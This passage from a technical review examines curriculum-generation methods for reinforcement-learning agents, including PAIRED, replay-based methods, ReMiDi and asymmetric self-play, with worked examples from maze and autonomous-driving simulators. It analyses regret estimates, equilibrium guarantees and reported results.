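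The generator is therefore not rewarded for unsolvable scenarios, so the agent gets little experience of them and little chance to learn to recognise one. The regret is zero in these scenarios only if all failures count the same. If the return falls with impact speed, as in the earlier braking example, the generator is also rewarded for an unavoidable crash that the second agent makes less severe by braking.

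Comparing a best return with a mean return makes the estimate less noisy, according to Dennis and colleagues, but it also biases it. If two equally good agents each solve a scenario half the time, then with four attempts the second agent's best return is almost always 1, while the trained agent's mean is around 0.5. The estimate averages 0.44 even though neither agent is better. In such cases PAIRED rewards the generator for scenarios that agents solve inconsistently, much as the p(1 − p) score does.

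Dennis and colleagues expect the generator to begin with easy scenarios. An agent that reaches the goal of a maze in M steps, out of at most T, receives a return of 1 − 0.9·M/T. If the trained agent fails and the second agent needs 25 of 250 steps, the regret is 0.91. In a harder maze that takes the second agent 200 steps, it is 0.28. The generator's reward is therefore highest for the easiest maze that the trained agent fails and the second agent solves, and it has to find harder mazes as the trained agent improves. In the braking example, regret was instead highest for the hardest solvable case, because the return there included no bonus for an easy success and the best driver was fully skilled from the start.

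### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee concerns a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing its own policy alone. Write U(π, θ) for the return of policy π in scenario θ. If the three players are in equilibrium, and the second agent and the generator are jointly playing their best response to the trained agent, then the trained agent's policy achieves

min over π, max over π_A and θ, of [ U(π_A, θ) − U(π, θ) ]

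where π_A is the second agent's policy. In words, no other policy has a smaller worst-case regret. The proof treats the generator and the second agent as one player. That player and the trained agent have exactly opposed interests, so the standard minimax theorem for two-player games applies.

The theorem assumes that training has reached an equilibrium, but training several networks at once is not guaranteed to reach one. The theorem covers only scenarios that the generator's settings can express, so it guarantees nothing about cyclists if the generator cannot place one. The smallest worst-case regret may still be large. Dennis and colleagues conclude that the agent solves every solvable scenario only under the separate conditions described earlier, that there is a clear gap between success and failure and that some policy can always succeed.

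Requiring a joint best response is also a real restriction, because an equilibrium only rules out gains that one player can make alone. Suppose the generator proposes only an empty straight road, which both agents drive perfectly, and both would fail at a junction. The second agent gains nothing by learning to drive junctions that never appear. The generator gains nothing by proposing one, because both agents would fail it and the regret would be zero. The generator and the second agent could gain only by changing together, so training may stop there.

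Dennis and colleagues prove that without this coordination, the trained agent still does at least as well as the second agent in every scenario at equilibrium. It could always copy the second agent, so its regret against that agent cannot be positive. The usefulness of this guarantee depends on the second agent's skill, and in the junction example it is of very little use.

The PAIRED paper also tested two variants that break the coordination. One draws both returns from a population of agents, and the other treats whichever of two agents is currently better as the antagonist. Agents trained with either variant solved simpler mazes than agents trained with PAIRED, but on the difficult test mazes they did better than agents trained on random mazes or with a purely hostile generator.

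### Early results and an uneven comparison

On a spiral test maze called Labyrinth, agents trained with PAIRED succeeded in 40 per cent of attempts, compared with 10 per cent for those trained with a purely hostile generator and none for those trained on random mazes. On a branching maze, PAIRED agents succeeded in 18 per cent of attempts and the other two groups in none. In another experiment, the generator applied extra forces to the joints of a simulated one-legged robot. Once these forces could be as strong as the robot's own, the hostile generator reduced the robot's reward to zero for the rest of training, while PAIRED's generator kept the task feasible.

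Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) point out in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that the original comparison gave PAIRED's generator a budget of 50 blocks but random mazes only 25. When both had 50, random mazes produced the better agents. Some of PAIRED's original advantage therefore came from denser mazes.

The generator also has to find some solvable scenarios before it can learn anything. Dennis and colleagues tried having the generator fill the grid cell by cell instead of using its original building actions. The mazes that agents solved had shortest routes averaging about 2 steps, compared with about 15 under the original actions. They attribute this to the untrained generator building mostly impossible mazes when it works cell by cell. Both agents score zero on those mazes, so regret provides no signal for improving the generator. The same could happen in traffic if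 most random arrangements of cars lead to unavoidable crashes.

### Failure and repair on a race track

Jiang and colleagues also applied PAIRED to CarRacing, a simple game in which the agent steers, accelerates and brakes a car seen from above. The generator defines a closed track by placing up to 12 control points. The agent earns 1,000 points for a full lap, awarded section by section, and loses 0.1 at each time step. The test tracks recreate 20 Formula 1 circuits, which are too intricate to build from 12 control points. There is no other traffic, and a limit on curvature should keep every track drivable. CarRacing therefore tests how well a curriculum teaches car control, but hardly tests how it handles unsolvable scenarios.

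PAIRED did badly here, averaging 26 points on the Formula 1 tracks against 341 for an agent trained on random tracks. (Jiang and colleagues give PAIRED's mean as 19, but their results for the individual tracks average 26.) In *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary*, Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) traced the failure through training. The generator found tracks on which the trained agent did worse than the second agent, and the trained agent never caught up. The tracks then became simpler and simpler. After five million steps the trained agent still could not drive plain round tracks that the second agent found easy, although both had learned with the same algorithm on the same tracks.

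The generator was rewarded for the gap between the agents, so it had no incentive to change its scenarios while that gap lasted. Dennis and colleagues had argued that rewarding regret leads the generator to the easiest unsolved scenario, and here it did. They assumed that the agent would then learn to solve that scenario, but this agent did not.

Mediratta and colleagues identify a second problem. The generator's choices narrow too early to a small set of designs, which they observed most clearly in mazes. The generator gets its reward only after completing a scenario, it has many possible designs to explore, and the two agents that determine its reward keep changing.

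They tested two remedies. The first gave the generator and both agents an entropy bonus, which is a small extra reward for keeping choices varied. The second was imitation, which penalizes an agent for choosing different actions from the other agent. In one-way imitation only the trained agent copies, while in two-way imitation each copies the other. The table gives mean returns on the 20 Formula 1 tracks over ten training runs.

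| Training method | Mean return |
|---|---|
| Random tracks | 341 |
| PAIRED | 26 |
| PAIRED, one-way imitation | 129 |
| PAIRED, two-way imitation | 220 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus | 498 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and one-way imitation | 386 |
| PAIRED, entropy bonus and two-way imitation | 641 |

The entropy bonus accounted for most of the improvement. Adding two-way imitation improved the results further, but adding one-way imitation made them worse. The order was reversed in mazes with 25 blocks, where the bonus alone gave a success rate of 45 per cent, adding one-way imitation raised it to 59, and adding two-way imitation lowered it to 39. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the two agents were already about equally good in these mazes, so the second agent had nothing to gain from copying the first. The remedy evidently has to be chosen for each task, which weakens the case that PAIRED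 needs little tuning by hand.

### Replaying and editing scenarios

The strongest competitors to PAIRED have no learned generator at all. Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) starts from random scenarios and keeps a store of those that seem most useful. Before each episode it decides at random, with even odds in these experiments, whether to draw a new scenario or replay one from the store. The replay probabilities combine two rankings:

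P(replay) = (1 − ρ)·P(score) + ρ·P(staleness)

P(score) gives higher probability to scenarios with a high estimated benefit, and P(staleness) gives higher probability to those the agent has not played recently, whose scores may be out of date. The weight ρ was 0.7 for CarRacing and 0.3 for mazes.

Robust PLR makes one change, which Jiang and colleagues derived from theory: the agent plays the new random scenarios only so that PLR can score them, and it learns only from replays. Ordinary PLR is in effect a mixture of two generators, one that maximises regret and one that picks at random, and the random one can pull the agent away from the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Jiang and colleagues bound the excess regret at equilibrium by

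2 × (highest possible return − lowest possible return) × (1 − p)

where p here is the share of training episodes that come from the store. At p = 0.5 the bound equals the full range of returns. Regret can never exceed that range, so at this setting the theorem gives no protection. Robust PLR raises p to 1 and the bound falls to zero, again assuming an equilibrium and accurate regret scores.

On the Formula 1 tracks, ordinary PLR scored 408 and Robust PLR scored 531, although Robust PLR learned from half as much driving. Both beat random tracks, and only PAIRED with both remedies beat Robust PLR. Mediratta and colleagues used three of the 20 tracks to choose their settings, but the lead of PAIRED with both remedies is just as large on the other 17. Jiang and colleagues also tried feeding scenarios from PAIRED's generator into the replay store, which scored 293, far better than PAIRED alone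 but worse than random tracks.

Replay works so well partly because it adapts quickly. PLR can switch to a different scenario as soon as the scores change, while PAIRED's generator changes gradually, through many small updates to a network. The random source also cannot get stuck on one design, as PAIRED's generator did. Replay took less computing time too, at about 100 hours for 250 million steps in the mazes against 160 for PAIRED. Jiang and colleagues suspect that regret in these tasks depends on only a few features of a scenario, so random search soon finds good scenarios. They expect this to stop being true in larger and more complex spaces, which seems likely for traffic scenarios with many vehicles, each with its own position, speed and behaviour.

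ACCEL, which Parker-Holder and colleagues introduced in 2022, relies less on lucky draws. It makes small random changes to stored scenarios and scores the results, so a complex scenario can develop over many edits instead of having to be generated at random all at once. In mazes with up to 60 blocks, Mediratta and colleagues measured a mean success rate of 61 per cent for ACCEL, 52 for PAIRED with the entropy bonus and 21 for plain PAIRED. ACCEL's lead over PAIRED with the bonus is within the variation between training runs, and ACCEL trained for 400 million steps against 250 million. Later work has applied replay and editing to urban driving.

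Mediratta and colleagues also combined ACCEL's random editing with PAIRED's two-agent regret estimate. The combination did worse than ACCEL in mazes and with a two-legged walking robot. They attribute the difference in the mazes to ACCEL's scoring rule, which uses no second agent. PAIRED's weakness may therefore come from its regret estimate as well as its generator.

### What the scores measure

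PLR and ACCEL estimate regret from the agent's own value function V, a network that predicts the return from the current state onwards. One common score, positive value loss, averages over an episode how much better things turned out than V predicted, and counts disappointments as zero. The other, MaxMC, uses the best return the agent has ever achieved in the scenario:

MaxMC = average over time steps of [ R_max − V(s) ]

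If the agent has succeeded once, so that R_max = 1, and V predicts 0.7 throughout, the score is 0.3. If the agent has never succeeded, R_max is 0 and the score cannot be positive, provided that V predicts no negative returns. This is true of both unsolvable scenarios and solvable ones that the agent has not yet solved, so MaxMC cannot distinguish unsolvable scenarios from the hardest solvable ones. PAIRED can, but only if its second agent is good enough to solve scenarios that the trained agent never has.

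Rutherford and colleagues checked whether either score is high for the scenarios an agent can learn from. They took an agent trained with PLR on JaxNav, their robot navigation task, and collected 2,500 random levels spread evenly over success rates from 0 to 1. MaxMC had no correlation with learnability, p(1 − p), where p is the success rate. It had a slight positive correlation with p, although regret in a solvable level where only success counts is 1 − p, which falls as p rises. Positive value loss had a weak correlation with learnability but was so noisy that many mastered levels scored as high as useful ones. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the agent sees too little of its surroundings for V to be accurate.

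This analysis covers one trained agent on one task, but the training experiments that followed are broader. The alternative, Sampling For Learnability (SFL), does not use V. By default it runs the current agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest p(1 − p), and repeats this after every 50 updates. Half of each training batch comes from these levels and half from random ones.

Rutherford and colleagues drew 10,000 random solvable levels, ran each agent ten times on every level, and picked out the levels on which that agent did worst. They then ran the agent again on those levels, so that a few unlucky attempts would not distort the result. SFL did better than PLR and ACCEL on the worst levels in single-robot JaxNav and in mazes. The methods were about equal when averaged over all JaxNav levels, but the hardest levels matter most for a driving agent.

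Regret remains a sound objective, since sampling by the true failure rate matched SFL when every level was solvable. The weakness is in how regret is estimated. SFL, however, needs a fast simulator for its extra trial runs. For graded returns, which p(1 − p) cannot handle, Rutherford and colleagues suggest using the variance of the return over repeated attempts at the same level, but they did not test this. In driving, that variance would also be high in an unsolvable scenario if the impact speed varied between attempts. Their evaluation excludes unsolvable levels, so it cannot show what an agent does when no route exists.

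### Regret that training cannot remove

Learning can stop even when regret is measured perfectly. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* with two T-shaped mazes. The goal is at the left end of one and the right end of the other, and the agent cannot tell which maze it is in. Reaching the goal returns 1 and choosing the wrong end returns −1. If the agent turns left with probability q, its regret is 2 − 2q in the first maze and 2q in the second. The larger regret is minimized at q = 0.5, where the regret in both mazes is 1.

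The other scenarios in the example are ordinary mazes, in which success returns 0.9 and failure returns 0, so their regret can never exceed 0.9. A generator that maximises regret therefore ends up proposing only the T-mazes, each half of the time, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. The agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes, yet it would still satisfy PAIRED's guarantee because its worst-case regret is as low as possible.

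Hidden information is common on real roads. Suppose a parked van hides the pavement, and in one scenario a child runs out from behind it while in another nobody is there. The two look identical until the child appears. If the reward includes progress, the best approach speed differs between them, so some regret remains whatever the agent does. A second agent doesn't solve this problem. If the second agent always turns left, it will succeed whenever the generator proposes the left-hand T-maze. Its success shows that the maze is solvable, but not that the trained agent could have known where to turn.

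The p(1 − p) score has the same weakness. An agent that guesses in the T-mazes succeeds half the time, so each maze gets the maximum score of 0.25. An agent trained with SFL would still learn other things, because half of its training levels are random.

Beukman and colleagues propose to solve the game in stages, starting with the ordinary regret game. The second stage fixes the agent's behaviour in every situation that can arise in the scenarios chosen so far, removes those scenarios, and plays the regret game again on the rest. Later stages repeat this until no scenarios remain. The researchers prove that the original worst-case guarantee survives each stage, and that the worst regret among the remaining scenarios never rises. In the example, the agent would keep guessing in the T-mazes and then learn the ordinary ones.

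ReMiDi, the algorithm from Beukman and colleagues, trains a new generator and a new policy at each stage. In tasks with a lot of irreducible regret, it kept improving after ordinary regret-based training stalled, and its final results were much better. They call it a proof of concept, since working through every scenario is infeasible in practice. The agent must also be able to tell from its observations whether it could be in one of the earlier scenarios. If a hidden-child scenario and an ordinary drive past a van look the same, the behaviour fixed for the first also applies to the second.

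## A curriculum that replays and edits scenarios in a driving simulator

PLR and ACCEL, the replay and editing methods of the previous section, worked well in mazes and on an empty race track. City traffic adds other road users, whose movements the agent cannot control or fully predict. This makes it harder to generate useful scenarios and to judge which ones are useful.

### An early test at junctions

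*Scenario-Based Curriculum Generation for Multi-Agent Driving* (Brunnbauer, Berducci et al., 2024) presents MATS-Gym, a framework for training one or more driving agents in the CARLA simulator. The designer describes a type of scenario in a scripting language and leaves some values open. In the curriculum experiment, one agent crosses a junction. The generator sets the agent's route, the number and speed of the other vehicles, and whether they keep a safe distance and obey traffic lights. An optimisation program searches for values with high estimated regret, and a PLR buffer replays earlier scenarios. Regret is estimated with MaxMC, which is the best return the agent has achieved in a scenario minus the return it predicts.

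Over 150,000 simulation steps, the generator moved towards straight routes and fewer, more careful vehicles. Brunnbauer and colleagues interpret this as adaptation to a beginner, but it could also result from the MaxMC score. A beginner achieves high returns only in easy scenarios, so MaxMC may favour these even if the agent would learn more from others. The team trained three agents with each method and tested them on 12 held-out scenarios. In this short experiment, the curriculum and plain PLR both had a modest benefit over training on random scenarios. Their agents did about as well at first and lost less performance later.

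A separate experiment trained four cars together, without a curriculum. In one version, the cars could choose only among high-level manoeuvres, while a built-in controller kept them in lane and avoided collisions. They seldom crashed, but they often blocked one another, and few completed their routes. Over-conservative driving can therefore result from the actions the designers allow, even without a generator trained to cause crashes.

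### Junctions as graphs

In *Automatic Curriculum Learning for Driving Scenarios*, Abouelazm, Weinstein and colleagues (2025) built on ACCEL to create a curriculum with many more variables. They represent each scenario as a directed graph. The nodes are evenly spaced along the lanes, and each is either empty or holds the agent, another vehicle or an obstacle such as a parked car. Edges between nodes record how they connect, such as which node is ahead and which is to the left. Another edge links each vehicle to its goal and, for vehicles other than the agent, also carries a desired speed and an offset from the centre of the lane.

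A random generator fills in the graph. It picks a junction, gives the agent a start and a goal it can reach, places the other road users, and sets their goals, speeds and offsets. An editor makes small random changes to existing scenarios. It can move the agent's goal, change a vehicle's type or speed, or add or remove a road user.

Because the nodes lie only on the road, the generator cannot put a car inside a building. This guarantees only that the starting positions are valid. Abouelazm and colleagues say it keeps every scenario feasible, but two cars can still converge on the agent in a way that no driver could escape, and the system does not check for this.

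The buffer holds up to 1,000 scenarios, and random ones fill half of it before training starts. The system then explores with probability 0.2 and replays with probability 0.8. When it explores, the agent drives a new random scenario to score it but doesn't train on it, as in Robust PLR. When it replays, the agent trains on 32 scenarios from the buffer, and the editor then makes two changes to each to produce new candidates. The system chooses which scenarios to replay using PLR's rule, with a weight of 0.7 on the score and 0.3 on staleness.

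### One scenario from creation to eviction

The score, which the team calls learning potential, is the positive value loss from the previous section:

U = (1/T) · Σₜ max( Σₖ≥ₜ (γλ)ᵏ⁻ᵗ · δₖ , 0 )

δₜ = rₜ + γ·V(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(s) is the return the agent predicts from state s onwards, and T is the length of the episode. The prediction error δ is positive when a step turns out better than predicted and negative when it turns out worse. The inner sum adds the errors from step t onwards, with less weight on later ones. Here γ is 0.99 and λ is 0.9, so an error ten steps ahead counts for about a third of its size. The maximum replaces negative sums with zero.

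Suppose an episode has four steps and the agent's predictions are exact except at the third, where another car unexpectedly gives way and δ is +1. The inner sums are 0.79, 0.89, 1 and 0, and the score is their average, 0.67. If the car instead pulls out unexpectedly and δ is −1, no sum is positive, so the score is 0.

This example, with invented scores, follows one scenario through the system. The random generator creates a T-junction where the agent must turn left across the path of one approaching car. The agent gets through more easily than it predicted, and the scenario scores 0.67. The buffer is full, so the new scenario replaces the lowest-scoring one, which has a score of 0.30.

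Later, the system replays the scenario and the agent trains on it. The editor then adds a second car and makes the first one faster. The agent sometimes gets through this variant and sometimes crashes. It gets through on the scoring drive, and the variant enters the buffer with a score of 0.50. Another variant puts a car so close that the agent crashes on the scoring drive, so that variant scores 0 and never enters the buffer.

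After more training, the agent crosses the original junction reliably and predicts its return accurately. The next replay lowers the scenario's score to 0.05. When this is the lowest score in the buffer, the next candidate with a higher score replaces the original scenario, but the harder variant remains. Without that replay, the original would have kept its outdated score of 0.67.

### Results at unseen junctions

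The agent receives a 256 by 256 pixel camera image and its own speed and acceleration. It chooses a target speed and a sideways position in the lane, and learns with PPO in eight copies of CARLA at once. All the scenarios take place at junctions without traffic lights. Abouelazm and colleagues compared the curriculum with training on a fixed set of scenarios and with random variation, using the same network and number of training steps. They report results up to two million "student updates". The table shows success rates at junctions that the agents had not seen. A traffic density of 1.0 means as many road users as the scenario allows.

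| Traffic density | Fixed scenarios | Random variation | Curriculum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 45% | 71% | 80% |
| 0.75 | 31% | 55% | 68% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 35% | 56% |

The abstract reports gains of 9 per cent in low traffic density and 21 per cent in high density. These are percentage-point gains over random variation, from 71 to 80 per cent in low density and from 35 to 56 per cent in high density. The relative gains are 13 and 60 per cent.

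These gains may not be reliable, because the paper does not report repeated training runs. The spreads it gives, such as a reward of 63.8 ± 38.4, describe differences between test episodes and do not show whether a second training run would give the same result. Results from earlier in training suggest considerable variation. In the densest traffic, the curriculum agent's success rate fell from 50 to 37 per cent between 1 million and 1.25 million updates, then recovered to 51. Its lead over the agent trained with random variation was 38 percentage points at 1 million updates, 13 at 1.75 million and 21 at the end.

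The curriculum agent led at all of these checkpoints, so the curriculum probably has some benefit. The size of the agent's early lead also supports the claim that it learns faster. At 1 million updates, it succeeded in 58 per cent of scenarios at density 0.75, slightly more than random variation achieved after 2 million.

It is less clear why the curriculum helped. It added more road users as training went on, and its later scenarios had more of them than the random ones, which could explain much of the gain in dense traffic. Abouelazm and colleagues did not test a fixed preference for dense traffic, like the one that matched the best curriculum in the largest experiment by Koprulu and colleagues. They also did not test the curriculum without its editor or with a different score, so their results cannot show that the learning potential formula picks good scenarios.

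The curriculum agent was no more conservative than the agent trained on random variation. It drove slightly faster in all three traffic densities, and every one of its test episodes ended in either success or a collision. But it still crashed in 44 per cent of episodes in the densest traffic, where its average speed was only 2.3 m/s (about 8 km/h). At that speed, the best driver from the earlier braking example could stop within about a metre, so if some of these crashes were unavoidable, the likely cause was the movement of the other vehicles. The test did not include a privileged expert, a reference driver with extra information, which could have shown which scenarios were solvable.

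### What prediction errors can and cannot detect

Abouelazm and colleagues say that the score is low by design for scenarios that are too easy or too hard. This is correct in an idealised case. Suppose the agent makes one prediction v per episode, and the return is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A success is then a pleasant surprise of size 1 − v, while a failure adds nothing. If the agent succeeds with probability p, the average score is

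p · (1 − v)

If the prediction is accurate, v equals p and the score becomes the learnability measure p(1 − p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. If the agent cannot tell the scenarios apart and predicts 0.6 for all of them, the score rises with the success rate. The table compares both cases with the true regret.

| Scenario | Success rate | True regret | Score, accurate prediction | Score, prediction always 0.6 |
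|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Solved half the time | 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Solvable but never solved | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Unsolvable | 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last column is consistent with Rutherford and colleagues' suspicion that mastered levels score high because value estimates are poor. A driving agent with a camera is also likely to make poor estimates, because it cannot see a car hidden behind a van or know whether an approaching driver will give way.

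The last two rows show that, even with accurate predictions, the score cannot distinguish an unsolvable scenario from a solvable one that the agent has never solved. The method tends to drop both kinds. This may be sensible early in training, but later it removes scenarios between the capability boundary and the physical boundary, where the agent most needs to improve. The editor partly compensates because it can approach such a scenario through a series of easier ones.

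Noise can have the opposite effect and keep an unsolvable scenario in the buffer. Suppose a crash is certain, but another car's random behaviour makes it equally likely to happen early, for a return of 10, or late, for a return of 20. The best prediction is 15. Half of the episodes then return 5 more than predicted, so the average score is 2.5, although the agent has nothing to learn. The same applies to a solvable scenario whose outcome depends mostly on luck. True regret would be zero in this unsolvable scenario, but regret has its own problem when information is hidden from the agent, as in the T-mazes of Beukman and colleagues.

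Jiang and colleagues proposed positive value loss as a regret estimate but called it highly biased, because it is based on what the current policy achieves in a scenario, and that policy may be poor. More recent papers suggest replacements, but all of them were tested in mazes, in games or on simulated robots, not in traffic.

Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, score levels by negative rather than positive surprise. They argue that hard levels usually go worse than expected, so their score measures how far the agent's prospects fall below the best it estimated along the way. In mazes where the agent sometimes needs a key to unlock a door, PLR did very badly with positive value loss or MaxMC, but with the new score it was the best of the existing methods. However, the new score can be high for an unsolvable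 level if the agent is too optimistic about it, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This excludes unsolvable levels, but also hard solvable ones until the agent first succeeds.

Cho, Im and colleagues (2025) argue in *TRACED* that positive value loss captures only one part of regret. They train a second network to predict the next state and add its prediction error to the score. They also favour tasks that seem to make other tasks easier. After the same number of updates, their agents solved 22 per cent more mazes than ACCEL's. In traffic, the prediction error would probably be largest around erratic drivers, and it would not show whether the agent could avoid them.

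*PACE* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) measures how much a scenario changes the agent. It makes a trial update on the scenario, computes the squared size of the change in the network's parameters, and discards the update. In unseen mazes, the method's average score was 0.96, against 0.81 for the strongest competitor. In a derivation they call idealised, Yuan and colleagues show that the agent's improvement is proportional to the squared size of the change if the update is small and follows the true gradient. In practice, the update follows a noisy estimate of the gradient, and the expected squared size of that estimate is the squared size of the true gradient plus the variance of the noise. An unsolvable scenario with erratic outcomes could therefore change the parameters a lot without improving the agent.

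Unlike PAIRED's second agent, none of these scores tests whether another driver could have got through.

### Other cars that learn how to behave

The graph curriculum sets the other vehicles' starting points, destinations and desired speeds, but it does not learn how they should react to the agent. In July 2025, Abouelazm, Ratz and colleagues from the same research group published *Diverse and Adaptive Behavior Curriculum for Autonomous Driving*, which adds this by training a generator that controls all the other cars at every time step. The generator receives information about the whole scene, while the driving agent relies on a camera, a laser scanner and measurements of its own motion. The generator also receives a difficulty setting λ (unrelated to the λ in the scoring formula), which runs from 1, the easiest, to −1, the hardest, in nine steps.

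Each of the other cars receives the reward

R = (1 − K) · (1 − |λ|) · R_own + K · λ · R_agent

K = exp(−d² / 2σ²)

R_own rewards the car for normal driving, which includes progress, staying in lane and avoiding collisions. R_agent is the driving agent's reward. K measures closeness and falls from 1 towards 0 as the distance d to the agent grows, with σ set to 5. (A minimum weight of 0.1 is meant to stop either part from disappearing completely.)

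At λ = 1, a nearby car is rewarded when the agent does well, so it helps. At λ = 0 it acts mainly in its own interest, and below zero it is rewarded when the agent does badly. If d is in metres, K is 0.61 at five metres. At λ = −1, the hardest setting, a car at that distance weights the agent's reward by −0.61 and its own driving by only 0.04. A car 15 metres away gives the agent's reward almost no weight. Close to the agent, the hardest setting is therefore almost the same as adversarial training, with no term for whether the agent could escape.

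The generator and the agent take turns learning, for ten iterations each. The generator practises all nine difficulty levels during its turn, while the agent practises one level per iteration. The agent's level rises if it succeeded in more than 75 per cent of episodes in the previous iteration, falls if it succeeded in fewer than 25 per cent, and otherwise stays the same. With probability 0.3, the agent practises an easier level instead, to keep it from forgetting earlier skills. Because the generator changes during its turn, an optional recalibration step then tests the agent at every level to choose where it should resume.

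The team compared an agent trained this way, with recalibration, to one trained in CARLA's ordinary rule-based traffic. Both drove at three junctions that neither had seen.

| Test traffic | Training | Success | Collision | Timeout | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Curriculum | 72% | 21% | 0% | 2.21 m/s |
| Rule-based | Rule-based | 76% | 3% | 18% | 1.35 m/s |
| Generator, λ = 1 | Curriculum | 65% | 31% | 4% | 1.81 m/s |
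| Generator, λ = 1 | Rule-based | 43% | 38% | 18% | 0.81 m/s |
| Generator, λ = 0 | Curriculum | 45% | 53% | 0% | 1.73 m/s |
| Generator, λ = 0 | Rule-based | 47% | 53% | 0% | 0.86 m/s |
| Generator, λ = −1 | Curriculum | 40% | 58% | 0% | 1.63 m/s |
| Generator, λ = −1 | Rule-based | 41% | 59% | 0% | 0.82 m/s |

Abouelazm and colleagues describe the curriculum agent as safer in rule-based traffic, but it crashed seven times as often there as the other agent, which trained in ordinary traffic without an adversary. Their criticism of the other agent's driving style is better supported. Its training made it over-conservative. It waits until every other car has left the junction, which helps it avoid crashes but often makes it run out of time. The curriculum produced a more assertive driver.

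In the generator's traffic, the curriculum agent was clearly more successful than the other agent only at the easiest level, even though only the curriculum agent had trained with this generator. At the two harder levels, the agents crashed almost equally often despite their very different styles. Many of those crashes may have been unavoidable, or both agents may have lacked the same skill, but the crash rates alone are not enough to tell which.

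The rule for adjusting difficulty has the same limitation, because it uses only the success rate. If more than a quarter of the scenarios at some level were unsolvable, even a perfect driver could not reach 75 per cent, and the agent would not move on to a harder level. The thresholds may also have been too far apart. At the test junctions, the curriculum agent's success rate ranged from 65 per cent at the easiest level to about 40 per cent at the hardest. If its success in training was similar, the rule would have stopped changing the difficulty at every level by the end, and recalibration alone would have determined what the agent practised.

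## A teacher that must solve its own scenarios: asymmetric self-play

A replay buffer can score a scenario without checking whether any driver could have got through it. Asymmetric self-play adds that check by making the generator drive its own scenarios. Zhang, Biswas and colleagues (2024), from the self-driving company Waabi and the University of Toronto (not the team behind CAT), apply the idea to traffic in *Learning to Drive via Asymmetric Self-Play*. They call the generator the teacher and the driving agent the student. The teacher combines the roles of PAIRED's generator and second agent, and must also keep its traffic realistic.

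### Two drives from one starting scene

Teacher and student are both policies that can control several cars at once. From the same starting positions, the method simulates two drives. In the mixed drive, the teacher controls some of the cars, the adversaries, and the student controls the rest. In the solo drive, the teacher controls every car. The rewards are

R_teacher = C_mixed − C_solo + β·(I_mixed + I_solo)

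R_student = −C_mixed + β·I_mixed

C_mixed is the expected number of student-controlled cars that crash in the mixed drive. C_solo is the expected number of cars of any kind that crash in the solo drive. I measures realism as the log-likelihood of a drive under recorded traffic, so a drive that people would rarely produce has a low I. The constant β sets how much realism counts. (The paper prints I with the opposite sign, but its argument only works with the log-likelihood itself.)

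Suppose an adversary and a student-controlled car collide in the mixed drive. Ignoring realism, the teacher earns 1 − 0 = 1 if it gets every car through the solo drive. If the same two cars also collide in the solo drive, both count against it, and it earns 1 − 2 = −1. The teacher is therefore penalized for proposing an unsolvable scenario, while PAIRED's generator earns nothing from one.

A training round has five steps.

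1. The method draws a starting scene and its map from recorded data.
2. It picks the adversaries at random and gives each one a target car.
3. It simulates the two drives, in random order. In the later drive, the adversaries repeat their actions from the earlier one.
4. It computes the teacher's reward from both drives and the student's reward from the mixed drive.
5. It adjusts each policy in the direction that raises that policy's reward.

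A crash count changes in jumps and gives no gradient, so Zhang and colleagues train with a smooth penalty instead. They cover each car with five circles and penalise two cars according to how far their nearest circles overlap, with a small safety margin. Another term draws each adversary towards its target. The simulator's equations of motion are differentiable, so the gradient can pass back through the whole drive. The penalty depends on the overlap and not directly on the impact speed, so it gives the student at best a rough incentive to soften a crash it can no longer avoid.

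### The equilibrium theorem

Zhang and colleagues prove a theorem about which scenarios a fully trained student can still fail. It has four premises.

1. The teacher and the student are in equilibrium, so neither can raise its reward by changing its own policy alone.
2. Their policies are universal, meaning that they can represent any behaviour. The student can therefore copy the teacher, and the teacher can copy any other policy.
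3. The scenario is solvable in the sense that some policy could drive all the cars through it without a crash.
4. The mixed drive in this scenario is realistic enough. Its log-likelihood exceeds that of the current mixed drives by more than 1/(2β).

Under these premises, the student fails the scenario only if every solution is less realistic than the failure by at least 1/β in log-likelihood.

The proof begins with a limit on the teacher's reward. If R_teacher were greater than 2β·I_mixed, rearranging the terms would give

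−C_solo + β·I_solo > R_student

If the student copied the teacher, it would earn at least the left-hand side, because it is penalized only for crashes of its own cars. The student would therefore gain by copying, which is impossible at an equilibrium. So R_teacher is at most 2β·I_mixed.

Suppose the student fails a scenario that has a more realistic solution than the theorem allows, and let I′ be the log-likelihood of that failure. A teacher that proposed this scenario and drove the solution would earn more than 2β·I′ − 1. By the fourth premise, this is more than 2β·I_mixed, and therefore more than the teacher earns now. The teacher would switch to this scenario, which an equilibrium also rules out.

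PAIRED's guarantee needed its generator and second agent to choose their best response jointly. Here one teacher both sets and solves the scenario, so an ordinary equilibrium is enough. The fourth premise excludes every scenario that is no more realistic than those the teacher already proposes, which makes it more restrictive than it looks. The paper defines an optimal student as one that fails exactly when all solutions are too unrealistic. The proof shows that the student fails only in those cases, but not that it must fail in them.

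### The limit that the student learns

The student loses 1 for each crash and β for each unit of log-likelihood, the measure of realism, that it gives up. It therefore gains nothing by giving up more than 1/β units to avoid a crash. With β = 0.5, for example, the limit is two units, which corresponds to a manoeuvre about seven times less likely than the one that crashes.

Suppose a crash would give the whole drive a log-likelihood of −4. The student's reward for crashing is then −1 + 0.5 × (−4) = −3.

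| Only available escape | Log-likelihood | Reward for escaping | Better choice for the student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm braking | −5 | −2.5 | escape |
| Swerve onto the hard shoulder | −8 | −4 | crash |

The student would earn more reward by crashing than by swerving, although the swerve is physically possible. The limit it learns can therefore lie inside the physical boundary, by a margin that depends on the designers' choice of β. Such a student may stop looking for a way out even when one exists.

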